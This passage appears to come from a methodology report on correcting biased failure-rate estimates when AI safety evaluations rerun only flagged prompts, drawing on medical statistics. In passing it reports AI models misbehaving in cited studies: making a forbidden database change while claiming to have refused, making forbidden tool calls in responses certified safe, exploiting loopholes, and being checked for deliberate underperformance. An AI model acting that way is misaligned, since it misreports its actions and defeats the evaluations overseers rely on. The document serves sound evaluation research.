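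All 59 flagged prompts are rerun, so each counts once, and together they contribute 59 × 42.5%, or 25.1 failures. About 94 unflagged prompts are rerun, and 3.6% of them fail on average. Each counts ten times, so together they contribute 33.9 failures. The total is 59 failures per 1,000 prompts, or 5.9%. Without the weights, the same 153 prompts would give a failure rate of 18.6%.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that a weighted estimate of this kind is right on average however the evaluator groups the items, as long as at least one item is randomly chosen from every group. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) tested an unweighted estimate of user satisfaction on conversations that users had rated, sampling rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. The estimate stayed biased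 even as the sample grew, and its 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

Weighting removes the bias but can leave a noisy estimate. With five reruns for each chosen prompt, the example uses about 765 reruns, but the standard error is about 1.2 points, twice that of the first run. Each unflagged prompt in the sample stands for ten, so including one more or one fewer fragile prompt changes the result a lot. Combining the weighted reruns with the first run in the best proportions reduces the standard error only from the first run's 0.58 points to 0.52. A second run of all 1,000 prompts would reduce it to 0.41.

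How the evaluator divides the sample therefore matters. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers on a benchmark by the model's confidence, then estimated its accuracy from 200 human labels. Labelling the same number of answers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 points, while labelling in proportion to group size gave 2.46. The bias was close to zero either way. Rerunning all the flagged prompts and few of the others is therefore less efficient, at least for estimating the failure rate.

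If the team never reruns unflagged prompts, those prompts have zero chance of a rerun, and their weight would be one divided by zero. Changing the weights on the flagged prompts doesn't help, because the data contain no reruns of prompts that passed. The weighting works only if every prompt has some chance of being rerun, a condition epidemiologists call positivity. *Overcoming Repeated Testing Schedule Bias in Estimates of Disease Prevalence* (2023), which weights people by their chance of being tested when earlier results affect the schedule, also has to assume positivity.

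An evaluator can sometimes fill the gap with a symmetry argument. If the first run and the reruns took place under the same conditions, a prompt is as likely to fail and then pass as to pass and then fail. About 34 flagged prompts pass a single rerun, so about 34 unflagged prompts would have failed one. The same reasoning works for six runs. If a prompt fails j of them, the chance that the first run was one of the failures is j/6, so each flagged prompt with j total failures counts as 6/j prompts. Adding these up gives, on average, the correct 151 prompts that would fail at least once in six runs, without a beta curve.

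The symmetry argument can't identify which unflagged prompts would fail. It also doesn't hold if anything changed between the first run and the reruns, such as the temperature or the judge. Rerunning a random sample of unflagged prompts would reveal such a change. In the example, rerunning 94 unflagged prompts once should produce three or four failures, and a count of 15 would mean the two sets of runs were not comparable.

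### Correcting a partial check by people

Symmetry doesn't help when the second check is a human verdict on the same response, because the judge's and the human's verdicts are not interchangeable. Weighting still works, and medicine has long used Begg and Greenes's version of it to correct for partial verification.

Suppose a judge flags n₁ responses and leaves n₀ unflagged. People check v₁ of the flagged responses and find d₁ real failures, then check v₀ of the unflagged ones and find d₀. The estimated numbers of failures in the two groups are

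F₁ = n₁d₁/v₁ and F₀ = n₀d₀/v₀,

and the judge's estimated sensitivity is F₁/(F₁ + F₀). In the earlier example, people confirmed 45 of the 83 flags and found one failure among 183 of the 917 unflagged responses. F₁ is therefore 45 and F₀ is 917/183, or about 5, so the estimated sensitivity is the correct 90% instead of 98%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which the correction reverses the conclusion. A scan is abnormal for 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of these 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan seems to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After correction, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%.

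The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to check does not depend on whether they are ill. A reviewer who opens the unflagged transcripts that look suspicious would break this assumption and make the judge seem to miss more failures than it does. If the reasons for checking are recorded, the analyst can apply the correction separately within each group of similar cases. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this using imaging and clinical information, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests at once.

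A larger difficulty is that the estimate can depend on one or two cases. If the reviewer of the 183 responses had found no failures, the judge's estimated sensitivity would have been 100%, and with two failures it would have been 82%. About a third of random samples of that size would contain none of the five missed failures. Cronin and Vickers report a cervical-screening study with a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

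They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the definitive test. The true area under the curve (the accuracy measure from the haemoglobin study) was 0.75. Corrected estimates showed little bias, averaging 0.758 over 2,000 repetitions, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. Testing more people didn't help if the extra tests went to people unlikely to be missed cases. When 60% of people had the definitive test but almost none of them were missed cases, the estimates were about as scattered as before. An evaluator planning an audit should therefore estimate how many missed failures the audit is likely to find, as well as how many responses it will cover.

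A prediction of which responses are failures can make the same audit more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the failure rate as

(1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)],

where mᵢ is the predicted chance that response i is a failure, φᵢ is the known chance that a person checks it, Rᵢ is 1 if a person does and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is the person's verdict. The estimate starts from the predictions and then uses the audited responses to correct them. Suppose a model predicts a 1% failure chance for each of the 917 unflagged responses, or 9.2 failures in total. If each response has a 20% chance of an audit and the 183 audited responses contain one failure instead of the predicted 1.83, the correction is 5 × (1 − 1.83), or about −4.2. That leaves 5.0 failures.

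The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided the evaluator fixes the audit chances in advance and makes each prediction without using that response's own human label. Good predictions reduce noise because the differences multiplied by five are smaller. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets the audit chances change as labels come in, as long as the evaluator knows each one. It uses AI judges' scores to reduce noise and doesn't require those judges to be unbiased or independent.

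### Modelling the recorded and unrecorded results

Manathunga and colleagues had no random sample to weight, since almost every second haemoglobin reading in their data followed a low one. Their hierarchical model instead describes how all the readings arise, including those that nobody took:

1. Each donor's true level T comes from a population curve f with an unknown average and spread.
2. Each reading is the donor's true level plus an error from a second curve, g, which is centred on zero.
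3. The analyst chooses a prior distribution for the unknown features of both curves.
4. A computer draws many combinations of curves and true levels in proportion to how well they fit the recorded readings and the priors.

The draws give a range of plausible values for the measurement error and for each donor's true level. For an evaluation, the population curve would describe failure probabilities and each run would be a pass or a failure. The beta fit above is a simple model of this kind.

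The model never mentions the retesting threshold. To see why it can leave it out, suppose staff retest a donor with probability h(x), where x is the first reading. A retested donor whose second reading is y contributes

f(T) × g(x − T) × g(y − T) × h(x)

to the likelihood, the probability of the data under a given set of curves and true levels. A donor with only one reading contributes f(T) × g(x − T) × [1 − h(x)]. The missing second reading could have taken any value, and the probabilities of all those values add up to 1, so it disappears. The terms with h depend only on the recorded first reading. They multiply the likelihood by the same amount whatever curves and true levels the analyst tries, so they can't affect which ones fit best. Statisticians call such a rule ignorable.

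The result holds only if the retesting rule uses only recorded information. If nurses also retested donors because they looked healthy, but didn't record that reason, h would depend on the true level and would not cancel. An evaluation team would have the same problem if it reran prompts because their transcripts looked like judge mistakes, without recording the reason. All first readings also have to stay in the data, including those of donors who were never retested.

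With normal curves, there is a shortcut for finding the measurement error. The analyst standardises every score using the mean and standard deviation of all the first scores, then solves

ρ³ − rρ² + (q − 1)ρ − r = 0

for ρ, the correlation between first and second scores. Here r is the average product of the two standardised scores among the retested cases, and q is the average sum of their squares. In the earlier example of evaluations flagged above 8%, the error variance was 4, but the usual method applied to the flagged pairs gave 3.2. Those pairs have an average r of 1.33 and q of 4.09, and the solution is ρ = 0.5. The errors therefore make up half of the total variance of 8, which is the correct 4.

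Manathunga and colleagues tested the full model on simulated donors with an average level of 150 g/L, a population standard deviation of 10 and an error standard deviation of 6. Only readings below 144 could trigger a retest. They used four combinations of curves and retested between 10% and 100% of low readings, with 25 data sets for each of the 16 cases. In 15 cases, the model estimated the size of the error with no detectable bias. Cutting the share of low readings retested from 100% to 10% made the average estimate 1.5 to 3.2 times less precise.

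The model estimated the shape of the error curve less accurately. When large errors were common, it underestimated how common they were, especially with few retests. In a separate test, Manathunga and colleagues fitted all four combinations to each data set and checked which best predicted new data. The true combination predicted best in 46% to 100% of data sets, depending on which combination was true. Choosing the simplest combination that predicted almost as well as the best worked better, identifying the true one in 184 of 200 data sets.

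The tests of bias fitted the same kind of curve that had generated the data, so they show only that the retest rule does no harm when the curves are right. Fitting the wrong curve is not always safe, as the beta fit to the 1,000 prompts shows.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The methods for reruns estimate how often the judge marks a failure. If the judge makes mistakes, the real failure rate may be quite different. As before, a judge with sensitivity s and specificity c flags a share q = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ) of the responses, where θ is the true failure rate. Solving for θ gives

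θ = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If the 5.9% in the example came from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the true rate would be 0.029/0.87, or 3.3%. Of the 59 flags, 30 would be real failures and 29 mistakes.

When failures are rare, the estimate depends mostly on specificity. With a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, it would rise only to 3.8%. With a specificity of 95% instead of 97%, it would fall to 1.1%, and with 94% it would be slightly below zero. A negative estimate means that the judge's assumed error rates don't fit the observed score, unless the mismatch is due to chance.

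*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges and shows when the raw score is too high. In the notation used here, this happens when the true failure rate is below (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is 23% for the judge in the example. Most safety evaluations have failure rates well below that, so raw scores from a judge like this one would usually be too high.

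They also give a standard error that allows for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose people have labelled m₁ real failures and m₀ harmless responses to measure sensitivity and specificity. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

With n = 1,000 and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval around 3.3% includes zero. Almost all of the uncertainty about the judge comes from estimating its specificity, so labelling 1,000 harmless responses instead of 100 reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten responses of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the rest.

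Published uses of the formula show that a small validation set can make the corrected rate unreliable. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, corrects the results of rapid HIV tests on 225 pregnant women in East Africa. The correction lowers the positive share from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's specificity on one set of films from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 94 labelled non-matches for a judge that looked for similar criticisms in reviews of scientific papers. The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge's raw rate was below 3.2%.

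The judge's error rates must also be the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the new set has a different share of failures, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is a failure. This condition is harder to meet when comparing two models. Suppose two models both fail 3.3% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 97% on the first and 95% on the second. If the evaluator uses 97% for both, the second model's estimated failure rate is 5.6%.

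*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Two AI judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. For one judge, s + c − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates could be worse than not correcting.

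A safer method in these simulations, PPI++, starts with the failure rate that people find in a random sample of each model's own responses. It then adds λ times the judge's flag rate on all the responses minus its flag rate on the sample, with λ chosen to reduce the noise. Suppose people find failures in 3% of 200 sampled responses, and the judge flags 5.5% of the same 200. If the judge flags 5.9% of all the responses and λ is 1, the estimate is 3% + (5.9% − 5.5%), or 3.4%.

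None of this corrects for selective reruns. The Rogan–Gladen formula would turn the pooled rate of 14.2% into 12.9%, which would still be biased by the reruns. The evaluator has to apply the formula to the first-run rate or a properly weighted rate instead. Edwards and colleagues did the weighting first because nineteen women had refused the HIV test. Weighting the other women to resemble the full group gave an estimate of 5.4%, and applying the formula then reduced it to 2.5%.

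### When nobody knows which results are correct

Sometimes there are no human labels, only repeated results from the same test. Levy and Kass studied this problem in screening for bacteria in urine, where only people who tested positive took the next of three tests. According to Fanshawe and colleagues, Levy and Kass's method estimates the condition's prevalence and the test's specificity, assuming the test's sensitivity is known.

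If a share θ of people have the condition, and the test is positive with probability s for them and u for everyone else, the share who test positive j times in a row is

θsʲ + (1 − θ)uʲ.

Each round adds one equation, so estimating θ, s and u together takes at least three rounds provided the test's error rates stay the same in every round (Walter and Irwig, 1988, *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*).

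The 1,000-prompt example fits these equations exactly because it has two kinds of prompt. On average, 59 prompts fail the first run, 25.1 fail the first two and 12.5 fail the first three. The only solution is the correct one, in which 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest fail 1% of the time. But small changes in the counts can change the estimates a lot. With counts of 59, 25 and 15, the estimated share of fragile prompts would be 6.6%. With 59, 25 and 10, one of the estimated failure probabilities would be negative. The equations would also return two groups if failure probabilities varied smoothly across prompts, and three rounds of counts would not be enough to detect this.

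Latent class models estimate accuracy without knowing anyone's true condition. Walter and Irwig apply such a model to the readings of three radiologists, who each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. All three saw thickening of the lung lining in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed between 24% and 36% of cases. A majority vote would have put the share at 4.5%.

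The basic model assumes that readers make mistakes independently. If they tend to misread the same X-rays, the model treats their agreement as evidence that they are right and underestimates their error rates. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (Kosack, Shanks and colleagues, 2017) shows how large this dependence can be. A rapid test called Vikia reacted falsely to 4% of 1,474 blood samples without HIV. Another test, Determine, had already reacted falsely to 124 of those samples, and Vikia reacted falsely to 37% of these.

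### Estimating from a flagged score alone

An evaluator may have only the score that triggered the flag. Clinical trials have a similar problem when they stop early because the results look good, since the estimated effect at that point is probably exaggerated. Manathunga and colleagues cite estimators that correct for this by accounting for the stage at which a trial stopped.

For a flagged evaluation, the equivalent is to look for the true rate μ at which the average flagged score would equal the score observed. With a threshold T and a normal error of standard deviation σ, the evaluator solves

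x = μ + σλ((T − μ)/σ),

where x is the observed score and λ is the function from the regression example. With a threshold of 8% and an error of 2 points, a score of 12% gives an estimate of 11.9%, since a score that high would have been flagged with almost any amount of luck. A score of 9.5% gives 7.7%.

The method needs no information about other evaluations, but it is unstable near the threshold. A score of 8.5% gives an estimated failure rate of about 1%, because on the rare occasions when an evaluation with a much lower true rate is flagged, its score tends to be just above the threshold. One full rerun would be far more reliable, with an error of 2 percentage points.

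## Which corrections suit AI evaluation pipelines

Most of these corrections come from medicine, where researchers had to use whatever readings the clinics had taken. An AI evaluator chooses the prompts, can save every response and can often run the same model again, so some corrections are easier to apply and others are unnecessary. No published study appears to have measured how much selective rerunning biases an AI developer's own safety evaluations, so examples such as the 1,000-prompt one show how the bias arises but not how large it is in practice.

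Whether a correction works depends on how the team chose its reruns, what changed between runs, whether errors are independent, how many cases there are and what the team wants to estimate.

### Choosing reruns from recorded results

The haemoglobin model could leave out the retesting rule because staff decided when to retest based on first readings, which the records contained. A script that reruns every prompt with a failing first verdict meets the same condition if it saves that first verdict.

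Retries after technical faults are harder to handle. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, allows a rerun only if a documented infrastructure fault makes an attempt impossible to score. Evaluators must not rerun an attempt because it scored low, or pick the best of several valid attempts. These rules stop them from selecting attempts by result, but some responses may still be more likely than others to hit a fault.

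*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes a case of this. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt any task for a more urgent one. Long responses are more likely to be interrupted, so restarting interrupted responses from scratch would leave too many short ones. The report calls this "mathematically incorrect". DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from the last one. Restarting with the same random seed would also avoid the bias on software that always gives identical outputs, but the model would have to regenerate the tokens it had already produced. The report discusses responses generated for training, but the same bias can affect an evaluation.

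Grabowski's *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper* estimated the effect by simulation. A DeepSeek model wrote 100,000 literary pieces in randomly chosen forms, and Grabowski then simulated interruptions at a constant average rate, so a response that takes time t survives with probability exp(−t/m), where m is the mean time between interruptions. With m set to 31 seconds, about 10% of requests failed, including 7.4% of haikus and 31% of novel chapters. Retrying the failed requests until they succeeded reduced the average length by 19.2% and the number of novel chapters by 22.4%.

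Such retries could hide safety failures. Suppose a model gives a long, harmful answer to a prompt 10% of the time and a short refusal otherwise. If interruptions stop 31% of the harmful answers and 7.4% of the refusals, retrying until a response finishes gives a failure rate of

(0.1 × 0.69) / (0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.926),

or 7.6%. The bias would be in the other direction if harmful answers were shorter than refusals. An evaluator who knows m can correct it by weighting each finished response by exp(t/m), but no weighting can recover responses that always exceed a fixed time limit.

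The evaluator also has to decide which faults are technical. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), AI agents ran companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, and the software recorded each one as an order of zero and a rule violation. Another model's failures disappeared once the software kept to a limit on requests per minute. But in the second round, the DeepSeek model failed seven times because it used all 12,000 of its tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Retrying those calls would have hidden a weakness of the model. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, has a sensible rule. Refusals and exhausted budgets stay in the results as failures, and a retry is allowed only after an infrastructure fault, with the same task, model checkpoint and seed.

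Dropping the faulty runs doesn't avoid the problem. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, excluded about 27% of the original trials as infrastructure failures. It kept and graded the attempts that ran out of time, and 11.8% of those passed. If a safety evaluation lost 27% of its runs and 5.9% of the remaining ones failed, the failure rate across all runs could be from 4.3% to 31.3%, depending on how many of the lost runs would have failed.

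UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a guide to the institute's evaluation software, warns that automatic retries can give error-prone inputs more chances to succeed. It advises evaluators to check whether results from retried samples differ significantly from the rest. This check is useful, but a difference doesn't prove that retries caused bias, because inputs that trigger errors may be harder anyway.

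### Keeping the model, environment and judge the same

The formulas for reruns assume that a prompt has the same failure probability each time it is run. Khurdi shows how an evaluator can get close to this by rebuilding the simulated company database before each run, fixing the software version, and stopping requests from switching to another provider. In Khurdi's replay test, only timestamps differed between fresh copies of the database.

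An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers has less control over the model. During the experiments for *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), requests for one DeepSeek model began going to a newer model on 19 September 2026, without notice. The experimenters excluded an affected rerun. If they had been checking a safety flag from August, a clean result from the new model could have made a real failure look like a false alarm. The model name returned with each response showed the change, so evaluators should save that name. But the name doesn't always reveal a change in behavior. Earlier that September, an instruction meant to shorten the old model's reasoning had started to lengthen it.

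The judge can change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported results on BrowseComp, a test of online research. Anthropic later improved its cheating detector and found nine more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. It marked them incorrect instead of rerunning the evaluation, so the model got no second attempt at those questions. The best single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. But Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the others may still include answers that the new detector would reject.

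When a judge changes, the evaluator can use the new one to rescore all the saved responses, including those the old judge passed. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a study of reasoning methods, stored the full text of every response and graded it again during the analysis. Rescoring saved responses can't correct for a change in the model, so reruns on a new version have to count as a separate evaluation.

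### Independent errors

Reruns are informative when a failure doesn't automatically repeat. In Khurdi's experiments, no model damaged the database on every run of a task. Khurdi detected damage without an AI judge, so judge errors couldn't have affected this result.

Reruns are less useful when results rarely change. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran 150 tool-use tasks ten times on each of three models at temperature 0. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks ever changed result, depending on the model. Changing the prompts produced about 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning them. The paper recommends doing a small rerun check, then spending the rest of the budget on altered prompts, grader audits or more tasks. This doesn't apply to every agent, since the SWE-bench scores described earlier varied by several points at the same temperature.

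Judgements can share an error even when the runs are independent. One family of models in Khurdi's study made a forbidden change to the database while claiming to have refused. A judge that reads only the transcript would count this as a safe refusal every time, and a second judge reading the same transcript might well agree. Similarly, in *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) reanalysed published records from a study of tool safety and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 20.6% of the responses that the study had certified as safe. The most useful second judge may therefore be one that looks at different evidence, such as a server log.

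### Enough retested cases

The American haemoglobin study covered 1.86 million donors, hardly any of whom had more than two readings. Two readings are too few to learn much about one donor, but with so many donors it is possible to estimate how true levels and errors vary. An AI developer might have forty evaluations, of which three are flagged. Rerunning those three gives three pairs of scores, which are far too few to estimate the size of the errors, let alone the shape of their distribution.

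However, the developer can rerun each flagged evaluation ten times. In the earlier example, the true failure rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, and so did the error in each score. The best estimate for an evaluation with n runs then weights its own average by n/(n + 1) and the average of all evaluations by 1/(n + 1). The average of all evaluations gets a third of the weight after two runs, but only a twelfth after eleven (the original run plus ten reruns). The developer could also ignore the other evaluations and average only the ten reruns, with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

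Extra runs can't make up for having few evaluations if the developer wants to generalise beyond them. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average over M tasks as

(τ² + E[σ²]) / M,

where τ² is the variance in true success rates between tasks and σ² is the variance from having a limited number of runs of each task. Rerunning reduces only σ². Treating the forty evaluations as a random sample of those the developer might have written, the standard error of their average can't fall below 2/√40, or 0.32 points.

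Corrections that use individual prompts need enough flags to estimate how failure probabilities vary. At the failure rates in Broadwater and Broadwater's data, one run of their 5,694 prompts would produce about 430 flags for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is enough, and about 36 for Gemma 3n E4B. A run of 1,000 such prompts would produce only about six flags for Gemma. With so few, one prompt that always failed could change the fitted curve a lot.

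### A fixed target

AI evaluators sometimes measure success differently across tests in the same report, as OpenAI did for two cybersecurity tests in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For one, which involves attacking web applications, OpenAI averaged the success rate over three attempts at each challenge because it wanted to measure consistency. In the other, a set of simulated network attacks, the model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Both measures are reasonable, but a correction for the average success rate would not correct the second result.

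If a model has a 5% chance of success on each of 16 attempts, and one success counts as a pass, it has a 56% chance of passing the scenario (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Two models with this ability would get different results about half the time. So when GPT-5.3-Codex passed the Firewall Evasion scenario and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it, the difference may have been luck. If a team gave a model another 16 attempts only at the scenarios it had failed, its overall chance of passing each one would rise from 56% to 81%.

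Reviewing the results can also change the target. OpenAI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited loopholes. Excluding them was right, since METR wanted to measure real ability. But reviewing only successes can't correct results that were wrongly marked as failures. Terminal-Bench has an AI judge check every passing attempt submitted to its leaderboard, but no failing ones. If an evaluator reviewed a test of dangerous capabilities this way, any remaining errors would tend to make the model look safer than it is.

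### A verdict on each correction

The table gives a verdict on each correction for an AI safety evaluation in which the team reran only flagged results.

| Correction | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the failure rate from the first run | Usable as it stands | The team must have saved every first result |
| Rerun every prompt and average all the runs | Usable as it stands | It costs far more than selective reruns |
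| Weight reruns by the chance of selection | Usable as it stands | Every unflagged prompt must have a known chance of a rerun |
| Begg and Greenes's correction for partial checks | Usable with changes | The audit must be large enough to find several missed failures |
| Hierarchical model of all results | Usable with changes | It needs pass-or-fail runs and many prompts |
| Clear a flag if it doesn't repeat | Usable with changes | The team must fix the rule in advance and read the flagged response |
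| Rogan–Gladen correction for judge errors | Usable with changes | The team must measure the judge's errors separately for each model |
| Regression formula based on normal curves | Unsuitable for a few dozen evaluations | Rerunning the old model alongside the new one is safer |
| Average each flagged prompt's first run with its reruns | Unsuitable | The unflagged prompts keep scores of zero |
| Discrepant analysis | Unsuitable | Nobody checks the cases on which the judges agree |
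| Latent class model of several AI judges | Unsuitable without human labels | The judges share too many errors |
| Estimate from a flagged score alone | Unsuitable | One full rerun is more reliable |

The hierarchical model is the hardest correction to judge. It uses all the data and can estimate each prompt's failure probability, but the beta curve fitted earlier badly underestimated how many prompts would fail at least once in 100 runs. A 10% random audit wouldn't reveal this error, because the curve is nearly right over five reruns. It predicts that about 10 of the 94 audited prompts would fail at least once, and the true average is about 9. The model is therefore better suited to deciding which prompts to investigate than to predicting rare failures.

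### What developers disclose about reruns

Readers can apply these corrections only if they know which results the evaluator repeated. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs behind each summary statistic. A developer could meet this requirement without mentioning an earlier run that it had replaced. The standard also covers supplementary runs, but only if they involved major changes to the conditions, so a simple rerun would not count.

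*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied this standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria considered, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and seven were met by none. All three developers used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None stated concrete conditions that would have overturned their conclusions. The checklist has no question about reruns, so the comparison doesn't show whether the developers had a rule for them.

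OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gives the number of attempts for its cybersecurity tests and explains that infrastructure problems limited one test to 34 of 40 challenges. For a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each and reported a result "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is a run), without explaining how it chose that set. OpenAI's descriptions of these tests give no rule for repeating one after an alarming result, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI repeated any. Its playbook on third-party evaluations, published almost three months after the card, lists the effect of retries among its research priorities.

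When developers can't complete a test, leaving the score blank is better than reporting one based only on the requests that succeeded. In the results for DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek left some scores blank for two rival models whose servers were too busy to respond. It also did not evaluate GPT-5.4 on long documents, because a large portion of the requests had failed.

Evaluation software often makes disclosure harder. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. In 31 cases the software dropped such runs without a visible count, and in 11 it absorbed serious errors into the score. They propose publishing each score with a "drops manifest" that lists the data left out of the calculation.

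*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) is an example of fuller disclosure. The study selected 2,025 scores and accounted for 105 additional attempts. Of these additional attempts, 49 had a recorded infrastructure fault, 11 were blocked by validation checks, and 45 stopped for unknown reasons. This breakdown lets readers judge how much the unexplained attempts matter.

### A precedent from drug testing

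Drug manufacturers have the same incentive to rerun tests that give bad results. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes companies that repeated a failed test until it passed and then disregarded the failure without scientific justification, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance".

The guidance tells companies to set a maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it because of the results. If the results are unsatisfactory after the last retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. A retest may replace the original result only if the company has clearly identified a laboratory error. Otherwise, the company should report and consider every result before releasing the batch. The guidance explains legally binding regulations but isn't itself binding.

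The FDA distinguishes retesting the original sample from taking a new one. Rescoring a saved response is like a retest, while rerunning the prompt is like taking a new sample. The FDA wants laboratories to examine the original material promptly, and an evaluator should similarly read the flagged response before rerunning the prompt.

The guidance also rejects averaging a failed result with its retests. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, and so do results of 80%, 85% and 105%. The average doesn't show that the first set tends to confirm the failure while the second suggests that the test may be unreliable.

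In one of the FDA's examples, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. The company might conclude that the first result was mistaken if a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch. An AI evaluator can't draw the same conclusion from seven clean reruns, because a model's responses vary from run to run, whereas the drug sample should be uniform. The FDA makes a similar distinction for tests that measure variation within a product, where an unusual value may be accurate.

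### A rerun plan fixed before the first run

An evaluation team can write a similar plan. In the 1,000-prompt example, suppose the team wants to estimate the average failure rate at the settings users will have, and to list the prompts with failure probabilities above 5%. The plan would start by stating those goals. It also has to define a failure, set the alarm threshold, name the model and judge versions, and say how the team will count refusals, timeouts and exhausted budgets.

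Next, the team sets a fixed number of reruns. Five reruns are enough to catch most prompts that fail half the time, but they can easily miss rarer failures. The most capable model that Khurdi tested damaged the database in 16% of runs of one task. A single run would miss that problem 84% of the time, and five runs would all miss it 42% of the time. Reducing this below 5% would take 18 runs. If the possible harm is severe, the team should either plan for that many reruns or keep the flag even if every rerun is clean.

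The combination rule can treat the failure rate and the list of prompts separately. The first run alone determines the failure rate. A prompt goes on the list if at least two of its six runs fail. If a person confirms that a response is seriously harmful, the prompt stays on the list regardless of the rerun results.

The team then audits a random 10% of the unflagged prompts, rerunning each one five times and applying the same two-in-six rule. People also read the first responses to these prompts to look for failures the judge missed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a similar check, in which another Claude model searched 1,000 random transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance. If a check of that size found no cases and missed none, the true rate would probably be below about 0.3%.

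A different judge then scores the flagged and audited responses without seeing the first judge's verdicts. The second judge should be at least as accurate as the first, just as the FDA advises that a second analyst be at least as experienced as the first. A person settles disagreements between the judges, but the team keeps the original verdicts in the data.

Finally, the team reports the first run, the reruns and the audit separately. In the example, the average results would be 59 failures in 1,000 first runs (5.9%), 125 in 295 reruns of flagged prompts (42%), and 17 in about 470 audit reruns (3.6%). The team also counts technical retries separately, by cause. If it departs from the plan, it records the reason before it runs anything else.

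### What the reruns cost

The table compares three ways of rerunning chosen prompts five times each. It shows average results for the 1,000-prompt example under the two-in-six rule, assuming a perfect judge. The standard errors use the first run and, where possible, the reruns.

| Prompts rerun | Reruns | Total runs | Fragile prompts found, out of 100 | False alarms | Standard error of failure rate |
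|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only | 295 | 1,295 | 48 | 0.4 | 0.58 points |
| Flagged, plus 10% of the rest | 765 | 1,765 | 52 | 0.5 | 0.52 points |
| All | 5,000 | 6,000 | 89 | 1.3 | 0.24 points |

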